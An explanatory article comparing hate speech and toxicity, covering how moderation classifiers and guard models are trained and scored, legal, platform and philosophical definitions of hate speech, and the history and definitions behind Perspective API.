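# Hate speech and toxicity in text: how the two concepts differ and why classifiers confuse offensive with hateful language

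## How text classifiers are built and scored

Hate speech and toxicity are two categories that online platforms and researchers use to sort harmful text. Hate speech attacks, demeans or incites against people because of a real or supposed group characteristic, such as race or religion. The usual technical meaning of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. People post far more than moderators can read, so platforms leave much of the sorting to classifiers, programs that assign a text to a category or score it for that category.

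Before programming a text classifier, someone has to decide what it should look for, and that decision determines which posts it should flag. A filter for profanity (swear words and obscene words, whatever their purpose) should flag the invented post "Forty minutes on this platform and still no f\*\*\*ing train." It should not flag a second invented post, "I wish Catholics well, but they don't belong in this country and it is time for them to leave." A filter for hate speech should flag only the second post, although every word in it is polite. Toxicity is harder to judge, since the first post is coarse but aimed at a train, while the second could well drive Catholic readers away.

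### From a definition to a decision

Work on a hate speech classifier starts with a written definition, and definitions differ. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested a range of classifiers on four English collections of labelled posts. The definition behind one collection, Dynamic, excludes attacks on people for being male, white or heterosexual. The definition behind another, HateCheck, lists sex, race and sexual orientation as protected characteristics without that exclusion. A post attacking men as men could therefore count as hateful under HateCheck's definition but not under Dynamic's.

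The next step is to gather texts. The MHS collection consists of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, whereas annotators wrote the Dynamic posts themselves to fool existing classifiers. These choices affect the share of hateful texts, which is 24% in the MHS test set and 55% in Dynamic's.

Annotators then label the texts using the definition. About three of them judged each MHS comment, answering "yes", "no" or "unclear". Paschalides and colleagues kept a comment only if "yes" or "no" had a strict majority. This is a common way to get one label per text, but it removes the comments that annotators disagreed on most, so the classifier is neither trained nor tested on them.

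Researchers usually split the labelled texts into parts. For MHS, 26,101 comments went to training, 3,245 to choosing between versions of the classifier, and 3,203 to the final test. In training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. One of the simplest methods, logistic regression, gives a weight to each word or short run of characters. To score a new post, the program adds up the weights of what it contains and turns the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and 2 gives about 0.88. If annotators marked many posts with a certain swear word as hateful, that word ends up with a positive weight, which also raises the score of a complaint about a train that contains the word. Neural networks can also use word order and context, but in this kind of training they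 still learn the category from labelled texts.

A test is only meaningful if the test posts are new to the classifier. The Dynamic dataset contains many posts that differ by only a word or two, and some of these near-copies appeared in both the official training and test sets. Paschalides and colleagues removed 14.7% of the training texts for that reason. Even a test without near-copies assumes that future posts will resemble those in the collection, as Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*.

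A classifier outputs a score, which can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from its machine learning course, a spam filter's score of 0.75 stands for a 75% likelihood that an email is spam. If the filter is calibrated, about three in four of the emails scoring 0.75 are spam. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of 241 papers that use or study the service. A Perspective score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a comment from an ordinary discussion has an 80% chance of being toxic.

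Someone has to pick a threshold to act on a score. Google's lesson uses the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Google warns against defaulting to 0.5 when the category is rare or when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. Hartmann and colleagues found that scholars using Perspective in their research chose thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

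### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest approach needs no training. A moderator lists slurs and swear words, and the program flags any post that contains one. This catches the post about the train but lets through the one about Catholics. Adding more words can produce false alarms. Yin and Zubiaga describe how hate communities have used ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" as code, but a filter that flagged every post containing "banana" would nearly always be wrong. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, advise anyone who must use a list to choose a short one whose matches are mostly correct over a long one that catches more.

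Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that trained classifiers replaced lists in much of the industry, but require thousands of hand-labelled examples. Another limitation, described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), is that a classifier learns only an approximation of the written policy, inferred from examples that people labelled by following it. If a platform changes its rules, someone has to produce new labels and retrain the classifier. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) observe in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that rules also vary between platforms, and even between communities on the same platform, which makes the need for retraining awkward.

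With a large language model, the policy can go straight into the prompt. In the usual setup, described in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The model produces a probability that the content violates the policy, and a threshold turns that probability into a decision. Language models trained specifically to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy are called guard models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how one of them, ShieldGemma, computes its score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but ShieldGemma uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the text counts as a violation.

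This makes the rules much easier to change, but OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model, which also needs more time and computing power. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select content that may be relevant and passes it to the slower model. Kath and colleagues describe a similar arrangement on large platforms, with language models handling sarcasm and other ambiguous cases.

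### Counting the errors

A false positive is a post that the classifier flags wrongly, as when a hate speech filter flags the complaint about the train. A false negative is a post that belongs to the category but gets through, as the post about Catholics might. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and runs one classifier over them at three different thresholds:

| Threshold | Hateful, flagged (true positives) | Not hateful, flagged (false positives) | Hateful, missed (false negatives) | Not hateful, passed (true negatives) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
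|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 9,880 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 9,810 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 810 | 10 | 9,090 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 91.8% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the category. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags 50 posts and is right about 30, so precision is 30/50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the category's posts that the classifier flags, here 30/100, or 0.30. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises recall to 0.90, but then nine out of ten flags are wrong.

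F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Google notes that when the two are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower one. At the lowest threshold, precision is 0.10 and recall is 0.90, so F1 is only 0.18.

All of these figures change with the threshold, whereas average precision summarises performance across thresholds. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the widely used software library scikit-learn, gives the formula as AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold, starting from the strictest. Each precision is weighted by the recall gained at that step. In the table, recall rises by 0.30 three times, and flagging every post would add the last 0.10 at a precision of 0.01. Average precision is therefore 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10 +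 0.10 × 0.01, or about 0.33. The software uses every distinct score as a threshold, not just the four in this example.

The accuracy column, which gives the share of all decisions that were correct, is the misleading one because it mostly reflects how the classifier handles the 9,900 posts that are not hateful. Accuracy is highest at the threshold that misses 70 of the 100 hateful posts. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.0%, higher than the same classifier at a threshold of 0.5, which finds 60 of the hateful posts.

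A classifier can have high accuracy on a mostly non-hateful dataset without detecting any hate speech, so researchers often report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes. In the MHS test set, 2,421 of the 3,203 comments are not hateful. Labelling every comment "non-hate" would be right 76% of the time, but Paschalides and colleagues report a macro-F1 of only 0.431 for this approach.

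Two systems with respectable overall scores can make very different mistakes. On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, Paschalides and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was only 49%. GPT-6 Sol caught 78% with a precision of 64%. A platform might prefer Luna if human reviewers check every flag, but probably should not if it deletes flagged posts automatically.

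In the same experiments comparing training with prompting, DistilBERT, a compact neural network, reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 when tested on the collection it was trained on. After training on MHS, it scored only 0.429 on Dynamic and 0.273 on HateCheck. Yin and Zubiaga had already collected reports of drops of around 30 points in earlier systems. The collections differ in their texts and annotators as well as their definitions, so these drops do not isolate the effect of a changed definition.

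Supplying a definition at the moment of use did not reliably improve scores. Paschalides and colleagues ran seven systems that can take written criteria, first without and then with each collection's own definition. Of the 28 comparisons, 8 showed a significant gain in macro-F1, 8 showed a significant loss, and 12 were inconclusive. With the definition, one small model changed its answer on 21% of the Dynamic posts, correcting its answer on 7% of the posts and introducing an error on 14%. Some of the losses may not reflect mistakes, because a system can follow the definition faithfully and still disagree with the annotators' labels. F1 measures agreement with those labels, not whether they capture the intended idea.

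### From concept to instrument

Social scientists have long faced this problem with ideas such as democracy. The political scientists Adcock and Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2002), separate disputes about what a concept means from problems in measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt their framework to AI. The framework begins with a background concept, the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, which Adcock and Collier call a systematised concept and others call a construct. Researchers then build an instrument that produces measurements of it. Annotation guidelines, classifiers and the rule for combining several answers into one label all count as instruments.

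Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". A researcher might narrow it to particular groups and to observable patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and then ask annotators to count the patterns in each text. Under that definition, the polite post about Catholics would score zero even with perfect annotators, since it contains none of the patterns. More training data would not fix this, because the problem would be in the definition.

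Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why such gaps are easy to overlook. Researchers can't observe constructs such as socioeconomic status directly, so they infer them from things they can observe, such as income. Income is a good guide for many people, but not for a wealthy artist who earns little. Swear words can similarly be used to infer hatred, but they give the wrong result for the train complaint, which contains swearing but no hatred.

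Construct validity is the extent to which measurements capture the intended construct in a meaningful and useful way. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Face validity means that the results look plausible, and content validity means that the instrument covers the whole construct. Discriminant validity, which means that the instrument does not also capture other constructs, matters especially for hate speech. If scores rise with swearing whether or not a post attacks a group, the instrument is partly measuring profanity. Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this is reassuring only if those measures are sound. Two classifiers trained on the same flawed labels may agree closely and share the same errors. The remaining aspects concern whether the measurements predict related facts, whether they support sensible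 hypotheses, and what happens when people use them.

A classifier should also be reliable, giving similar results for similar inputs, including at different times. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes.

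A classifier that is valid for one use may also not be valid for another. Hartmann and colleagues report a test that compared Perspective's scores on tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility, a concept similar but not identical to toxicity. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

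## What counts as hate speech

Lawmakers, platforms and philosophers have written many definitions of hate speech, but none is generally accepted. The definitions disagree, for example, about a hypothetical post that wishes Catholics well but tells them to leave the country. Some cover the post because it calls for excluding people because of their religion, while others leave it out because it is unlikely to move anyone to act.

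### International and European definitions

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains one of the narrowest definitions of hate speech, though it never uses the term. It obliges states to prohibit "any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Article 19 protects freedom of expression, so courts need a way to determine the boundary between the two articles. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, brought experts together in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012 to agree on guidance.

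The result was the Rabat Plan of Action, whose English text appears in OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013). It refers legislators to strict definitions of the treaty's terms. Hatred means "intense and irrational emotions" of enmity and detestation towards a group. Advocacy requires intending to promote that hatred publicly. Incitement means statements about a group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members.

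The plan also proposes a six-part test for deciding whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime:

- Context: what was happening socially and politically when the person spoke?
- Speaker: what standing does the person have with the audience?
- Intent: did the person mean to incite hatred? Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- Content and form: how direct and provocative were the words, and what kind of argument did they make?
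- Extent: how public and how frequent was the statement, and how many people did it reach?
- Likelihood: was there a reasonable probability that it would incite action against the group, whether or not anyone acted?

A statement must meet all six parts of the test, according to a one-page summary from OHCHR (2022). If an unknown user sends the post about Catholics to fifty followers in a peaceful country, it fails on at least extent and likelihood. If a president broadcasts the same words during a week of attacks on churches, the context, speaker and extent all change, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. Only the part on content and form concerns the words, so a classifier given only the text cannot apply the test.

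Speech that falls short of a crime may still have legal consequences. The Rabat plan distinguishes criminal speech from speech that could justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions, and from speech that deserves no sanction but raises concerns about tolerance and civility. In guidance for its field staff, the United Nations says that states may restrict some hate speech that is not criminal, but only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

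The EU's 2008 Framework Decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. Member states can limit the offence to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. The list omits sex, sexual orientation and disability, but countries can add them.

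Two other international definitions are much broader because they guide general policy and do not define a crime. *From Hate Speech to Toxicity* (Bortone and Pasta, 2026) presents them alongside the legal texts. The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech (2019) covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are", and does not require incitement. The Council of Europe's Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16 covers expression that promotes or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination, or that denigrates people, because of "real or attributed" characteristics. The word "attributed" includes cases of mistaken identity, such as anti-Muslim abuse of a Sikh man. Both definitions would cover the post about Catholics.

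### Why US law has no such category

American courts treat hateful speech as protected by the First Amendment unless it falls into one of a few categories, such as incitement, true threats and "fighting words", meaning face-to-face insults likely to provoke a violent reaction.

Bortone and Pasta pick out three Supreme Court cases. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the court upheld a man's conviction for distributing a leaflet that defamed Black people as a group. It has never formally overruled that decision, but later decisions have left it with little force. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that the state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) concerned a teenager who had burned a cross in a Black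 family's yard. The city could have charged him with arson or making threats, but it used an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race, religion or gender. The court struck down the ordinance because it singled out particular messages.

A threat to kill a Catholic can therefore be a crime in the United States, but because it is a threat, not because it is hate speech. The polite post is lawful there. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it refused to let Article 20 restrict any speech that its constitution protects.

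### Platform rules

Platforms can ban speech that is legal, and most of their rules go well beyond incitement. Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits direct attacks on people because of protected characteristics. The first, more serious tier includes comparisons with insects or other animals, accusations of violent crime, slurs, and stereotypes historically linked to violence, such as Holocaust denial. The second tier includes calls for exclusion, insults and some cursing. The policy protects refugees and migrants only from first-tier attacks, so a user may call migrants stupid but may not compare them to cockroaches.

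The post about Catholics looks like a second-tier call for exclusion. But Meta says it leaves room for such calls in discussions of political or religious topics, so the outcome is hard to predict.

Meta rewrote this policy in January 2025 and replaced the term "hate speech" with "hateful conduct". Fortune (2025) reported that the company deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote offline violence. Meta also added an exception to its ban on insults about mental illness. Users may now call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Meta cites political and religious debate as the reason. A post calling gay people mentally ill was therefore prohibited before the change and permitted after it, though its likely effect on readers was the same. The company also dropped its explicit bans on denying that a protected group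 exists and on describing women as household objects, and it now allows arguments for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs.

In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, considered the new rules in its *Multiple Case Decision* on two videos about transgender people. The board let Meta leave both videos up, over the objections of a minority. It also told Meta to frame its rules neutrally and remove the word "transgenderism". The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning* reported that Meta was still "assessing feasibility" in March 2026. The word remained in the policy in late November.

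YouTube's *Hate speech policy* prohibits content that promotes violence or hatred against people because of their group status. Its list of protected groups includes military veterans, and victims of major violent events and their relatives, none of whom are on Meta's list. In 2025 YouTube removed "gender identity and expression" from the list (Tubefilter, *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules*, 2025). The LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD took this as a sign that transgender people had lost protection, while YouTube maintained that its policy had not changed (GLAAD, *2025 Social Media Safety Index*, 2025). Since "gender" is still on the list, moderators may well apply it to transgender people, but the text no longer makes this clear to users.

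One sentence in X's general rules forbids attacking people on any of eleven grounds, which include gender identity but not immigration status. The sentence does not explain what an attack is, and X stated in a late 2023 report to California that its terms of service did not define "hate speech".

| Definition | What it covers | Grounds | The post about Catholics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20(2) with the Rabat test | Advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence | Nationality, race, religion | Almost certainly not a crime |
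| EU Framework Decision (2008) | Public incitement to violence or hatred | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Only if a court finds that it incites hatred |
| UN Strategy (2019) | Attacks and pejorative or discriminatory language | Open list | Covered |
| Council of Europe (2022) | Incitement, promotion or justification of hatred or discrimination; denigration | Open list, real or attributed | Covered |
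| US law | No general category | None | Lawful |
| Meta | Direct attacks, in two tiers | Closed list, plus limited protection for migrants | Probably covered, as a call for exclusion |
| YouTube | Promotion of violence or hatred | Closed list, including veterans | Unclear |
| X | Attacks on people | Closed list of eleven | Depends on the meaning of "attack" |

### What makes hate speech wrong

Definitions of hate speech differ partly because they serve different purposes. Criminal courts try to prevent violence and discrimination, while platforms also want to keep their users. Philosophers have asked more directly what is wrong with hate speech, and each answer implies a different definition.

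In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Jeremy Waldron argues that hate speech is wrong because it attacks people's dignity, by which he means their standing as equal members of society. People need some assurance that they can go to work, school or the shops without others treating them as outcasts. A poster with the message that Muslims should get out undermines that assurance and shows other bigots that they are not alone. Waldron distinguishes this harm from offence. He does not think hurt feelings are enough, and a person's standing can suffer without any rude words. On his account, the polite post about Catholics is much more likely to count as hate speech than a string of obscenities about someone's driving.

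The most serious difficulty is empirical. The philosopher Robert Mark Simpson has questioned whether hate speech really lowers its targets' social standing, and in a country with strong equality laws, one leaflet may make no difference. Waldron answers that the harm accumulates like pollution, where millions of individually negligible contributions together do serious damage. This explains how the harm could occur without any single post causing much of it, but does not show that it does occur, and offers little help in deciding whether a particular post is hate speech.

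Rae Langton focuses on what speakers do in speaking, rather than on the effects that follow. She draws on J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances are actions, as when a registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married. In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), an article mainly about pornography, Langton gives the example of a legislator in apartheid South Africa declaring that Black people are not allowed to vote. The declaration itself subordinates them, because it ranks them as inferior, takes away their powers and legitimizes discrimination against them. Langton and others later applied the idea to racist hate speech more widely. Bortone and Pasta describe a related argument from *Words That Wound* (1993), whose contributors, including the legal scholar Mari Matsuda, preferred the term "assaultive speech" and treated exclusion and subordination as real injuries.

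Unlike a legislator, an anonymous user or a stranger on a train seems to have no authority. Ishani Maitra replied in 2012 that speakers can gain authority when nobody challenges them. On her view, if a man racially abuses a woman in a crowded carriage and every passenger stays silent, their silence gives him authority. This is plausible for the carriage, but it means that whether speech subordinates someone depends on how bystanders react. A racist post that draws hundreds of condemnations might not subordinate anyone, even though it would still be hate speech under most definitions.

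In *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017), Alexander Brown doubts that all hate speech shares a single wrong. He argues that the emotion of hatred is not essential, since a person who publishes racist jokes to earn advertising money may hate no one. He then treats hate speech as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept. Its instances, like games in Wittgenstein's example, have overlapping similarities but no feature common to all of them. Slurs, Holocaust denial and calls for deportation might belong together in this way.

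Such a concept seems to give a judge or an annotator nothing definite to apply. Brown can reply that he is analysing the general concept, and that a legislature or a research team may draw a sharper line for its own purpose. In measurement terms, that sharper line is the construct. Brown's view also means that anyone defending a definition has to explain what they need it for, not merely claim that it captures what hate speech really is.

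### Five decisions behind a definition

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) also starts from purpose. The team, which included a specialist in criminal law, identified five decisions that anyone writing a definition should make, rather than proposing one. It marked some options as standard because they recur in research and generally have support in law.

The first decision is which target groups to include. For example, a system that supports law enforcement in Belgium would have to treat language as a protected characteristic, but one in the Netherlands would not.

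A definition of hate speech must also settle whether to include attacks on dominant groups, which society generally favours and does not stigmatise. It can exclude these attacks, treat them like attacks on any other group, or include them under stricter conditions. For example, it might count calls for violence against a dominant group but not insults.

The next criterion is the speaker. A definition might exempt people who use a slur about their own group to reclaim it. It might also consider the speaker's power, but sources differ on whether power should count against the speaker. A technology company's chief executive who belittles female engineers can do more harm than an ordinary user, and the Rabat test also considers a speaker's standing. Dutch law, however, gives politicians extra latitude when they contribute to political debate. Researchers often have only the text of a post, so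 Khurana and colleagues set no standard option for this criterion.

The fourth decision is whether the text refers negatively to the group. The team requires a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur that links the abuse to group membership. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it is not hate speech even if the person it addresses belongs to a minority. Adding a slur at the end would make it hate speech. This link separates hateful from merely offensive wording, and it can be implicit. In one of the team's examples, someone tweeting about a train accident asks whether the drivers had certain names, all stereotypical of one group, and adds a hashtag about refugees.

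The last decision is which potential consequences matter. Definitions normally include incitement to hatred or violence, while incitement to discrimination and general insults to a group are optional. Nobody has to prove that the consequence occurred, but a definition should indicate how severe the potential consequence must be, since "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence but differ in severity.

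### Hard cases

#### Men and majorities

Hate speech rules can protect dominant groups as well as others, so they may cover a post saying that men are trash. Facebook (2018) discussed a similar case at a policy meeting. Its research had found that people considered "boys are gross" less severe than the same remark about the trans community, but its rules prohibited both. Meta still protects both sexes, with a narrow exception for people who curse a gender during a romantic break-up. Khurana and colleagues note that Dutch law does not always distinguish dominant groups from others either.

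Waldron's and Langton's accounts suggest a reason to distinguish attacks on dominant groups from attacks on other groups. If hate speech is wrong because it lowers people's standing, an attack on a group whose standing is secure will usually do less damage. But dominance depends on place. Hindus are a large majority in India and a small minority in Pakistan, so an annotator would need to know where a post circulated before labelling it. Protecting all groups equally is easier to apply and doesn't require moderators to rank groups, but it treats remarks with very different effects as equivalent. The choice can also change estimates of how much hate speech there is.

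#### A party's voters

A post comparing a party's voters to rats is dehumanising, but Article 20(2), the EU Framework Decision and the three platforms' lists do not include political affiliation among their grounds. At least one platform left it out deliberately. When X, then called Twitter, consulted the public about banning dehumanising language, respondents objected that protecting all "identifiable groups" went too far. They wanted to be able to use such language about political groups and hate groups, according to X's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019).

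One argument for leaving political affiliation off lists of protected characteristics is that democratic debate requires harsh criticism of political opponents, including their voters. This is stronger than the argument that people choose their politics, because every list includes religion, which people can also change, and some include veterans, most of whom chose to enlist. But where nearly all of a party's supporters belong to one ethnic group, an attack on its voters may be an attack on that group. Meta allows for this by sometimes treating particular words as proxies for protected characteristics, depending on the local situation.

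#### A religion and its believers

Under the Rabat plan, restrictions on speech should protect believers from hostility, discrimination and violence, but should not shield religions from criticism. Freedom of religion, according to the plan, does not include a right to have one's faith protected from ridicule, and states with blasphemy laws should repeal them. Meta likewise protects people "rather than concepts or institutions", but makes an exception when an attack on a belief is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination against the people who hold it.

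Most definitions of hate speech therefore exclude "Islam is false" but include "Muslims are vermin". The hashtag #BanIslam, which appears in an early hate speech dataset, is harder to classify. Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that it might target the religion, but they think it can clearly harm Muslims and see little value in it for public debate. A government could enforce such a ban only by stopping Muslims from practising their religion, which is another reason to treat the hashtag as an attack on people, even though it names only the religion.

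#### One person, or part of a group

Most definitions protect individuals as well as groups, provided the attack concerns a group characteristic. Calling a Jewish colleague lazy insults only her, but calling her greedy "like all Jews" insults everyone else in the group too. YouTube prohibits shouting at someone that a protected group are "pests", whether or not that person belongs to the group. It also handles some attacks on individuals under its harassment policy, including prolonged or malicious insults based on protected status, so a count of removals under the hate speech policy alone could miss abuse that a researcher would call hate speech.

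Accusations against part of a group raise a different problem, because Meta exempts attacks on less than half of a group. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video in which a Scottish councillor seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped local women. Meta left it up because it accused only some refugees. The Oversight Board overruled Meta in September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. Meta and the Board's members all applied the same written rule but disagreed about whom the video attacked. The majority of the Board understood it as accusing refugees as a whole of sexual violence, while a minority thought that it targeted the politician's supposed opinions and that political speech deserved more protection.

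### Common ground and open choices

Despite these differences, nearly all the definitions require an attack on people based on a characteristic they share, or seem to share, with a group. The lists of characteristics have race, national or ethnic origin, and religion in common. No definition here requires swearing, and those that mention hatred generally mean hatred that the speech may promote in others, so speech can qualify even if the speaker is calm. US law is the exception because it has no legal category of hate speech.

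The rest of the definition is a matter of choice: which other groups to include, whether dominance or the speaker's identity matters, whether the speaker must intend harm, and whether to count insults or only incitement. A choice that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. A prosecutor needs a high threshold because a conviction can send someone to prison. A researcher who used the same threshold to study what minorities encounter online would miss most of it.

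Researchers often leave these choices unstated. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related kinds of abuse. For 23 of them, the creators reported no definition, and for another 71 they adopted an existing one. Definitions most often specified the basis for the hatred (60%), while fewer specified intent (36%). Khurana and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 English-language datasets. The definitions for 18 named target groups, but only four explicitly limited themselves to non-dominant groups, and none addressed who was speaking. When a definition does not specify whether men count as a target, each annotator has to decide, so two who follow the instructions faithfully can label the same post differently.

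## What counts as toxicity

Toxicity depends on how a comment treats the people in a discussion and whether it is likely to make them leave, whereas hate speech depends on whom a comment attacks and why. An insult can be toxic whether it attacks someone's religion or their hobby.

### From personal attacks to toxic comments

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the origin of Perspective API to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that began in 2014 and was aimed mainly at women in the video game industry. The group concluded that abuse silences people and that human moderators cannot read enough comments to prevent it.

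Researchers from Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation first tried to detect personal attacks and harassment, a narrower category than toxicity. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowd workers whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained "a personal attack or harassment". About ten people judged each of 115,737 comments. In a random sample, a majority of annotators saw an attack in only 0.9% of comments, which gave a classifier few examples of attacks to learn from. The team therefore took most of the collection from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. A majority saw an attack in 16.9% of those comments.

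The annotators often disagreed, so the team trained classifiers to predict the share of annotators who considered a comment an attack. If seven out of ten did, the target was 0.7. This preserved the difference between a comment that everyone considered an attack and one that divided people. These classifiers also predicted the majority's view slightly better than those trained on majority labels alone.

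When Google launched Perspective in 2017, the question had broadened from personal attacks to toxicity, which doesn't require a target. A complaint about a late train, for example, could be toxic. Google hoped that news sites would use the service. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, moderators at the New York Times were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper opened only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

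Jigsaw then spread the concept through three public competitions on Kaggle, Google's site for machine learning contests. About 4,500 teams entered the first. For one public collection, Jigsaw showed most comments to 3 to 10 people and a few to as many as thousands, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. One entrant, the company Unitary, released an open-source classifier called Detoxify that came close to the winning score. Researchers who use Detoxify adopt Jigsaw's concept of toxicity even if they never use Perspective.

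### The definition and its attributes

Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition covers both the comment and its likely effect, but it doesn't mention groups, hatred or swearing.

Perspective also scores narrower attributes separately. The documentation of the *perspective package*, which lets users access the service from the programming language R, defines several of them in one line each. The last two columns below show how the definitions apply to two invented posts, not scores from Perspective.

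| Attribute | What it covers | A complaint about "no f\*\*\*ing train" | A polite post telling Catholics to leave the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comments, or ones very likely to make someone leave | No | Unclear |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful comments about people because of their identity | No | Yes |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments about a person or group | No | Probably |
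| Profanity | Swearing and other obscene language | Yes | No |
| Threat | An intention to hurt a person or group | No | No |

Another attribute covers sexually explicit text. The severe toxicity score comes from the same human judgements as the main score. Annotators rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw built the severe score to identify comments at the top of that scale. It should be less sensitive than the main score to friendly swearing.

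Identity attack is the attribute closest to hate speech. The boundaries between the others are loose. Under a literal reading of the definition of insult, "The minister handled this badly" qualifies because it is a negative comment about a person. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw never explained how the attributes relate to one another or to toxicity as a whole, or whether the list is complete. If a comment scores high for insult but low for toxicity, a reader can't tell from the definitions whether one of the scores is wrong.

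### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

Under the public definition, a toxic comment has to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that annotators worked with a looser rule. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop reproduce, required only one of these conditions, so they covered any comment that was rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

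Suppose ten annotators read the complaint "Forty minutes on this platform and still no f\*\*\*ing train." Six find it rude, and one of those six would leave the discussion because of it. Under the "or" rule, six annotators call the comment toxic, so the training target is 0.6. Under the "and" rule, only one does, so the target is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that reproduced these targets would flag the complaint only under the "or" rule.

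The "or" rule can also cover polite comments. A courteous but long and tedious comment might make people leave a discussion, which would make it toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition.

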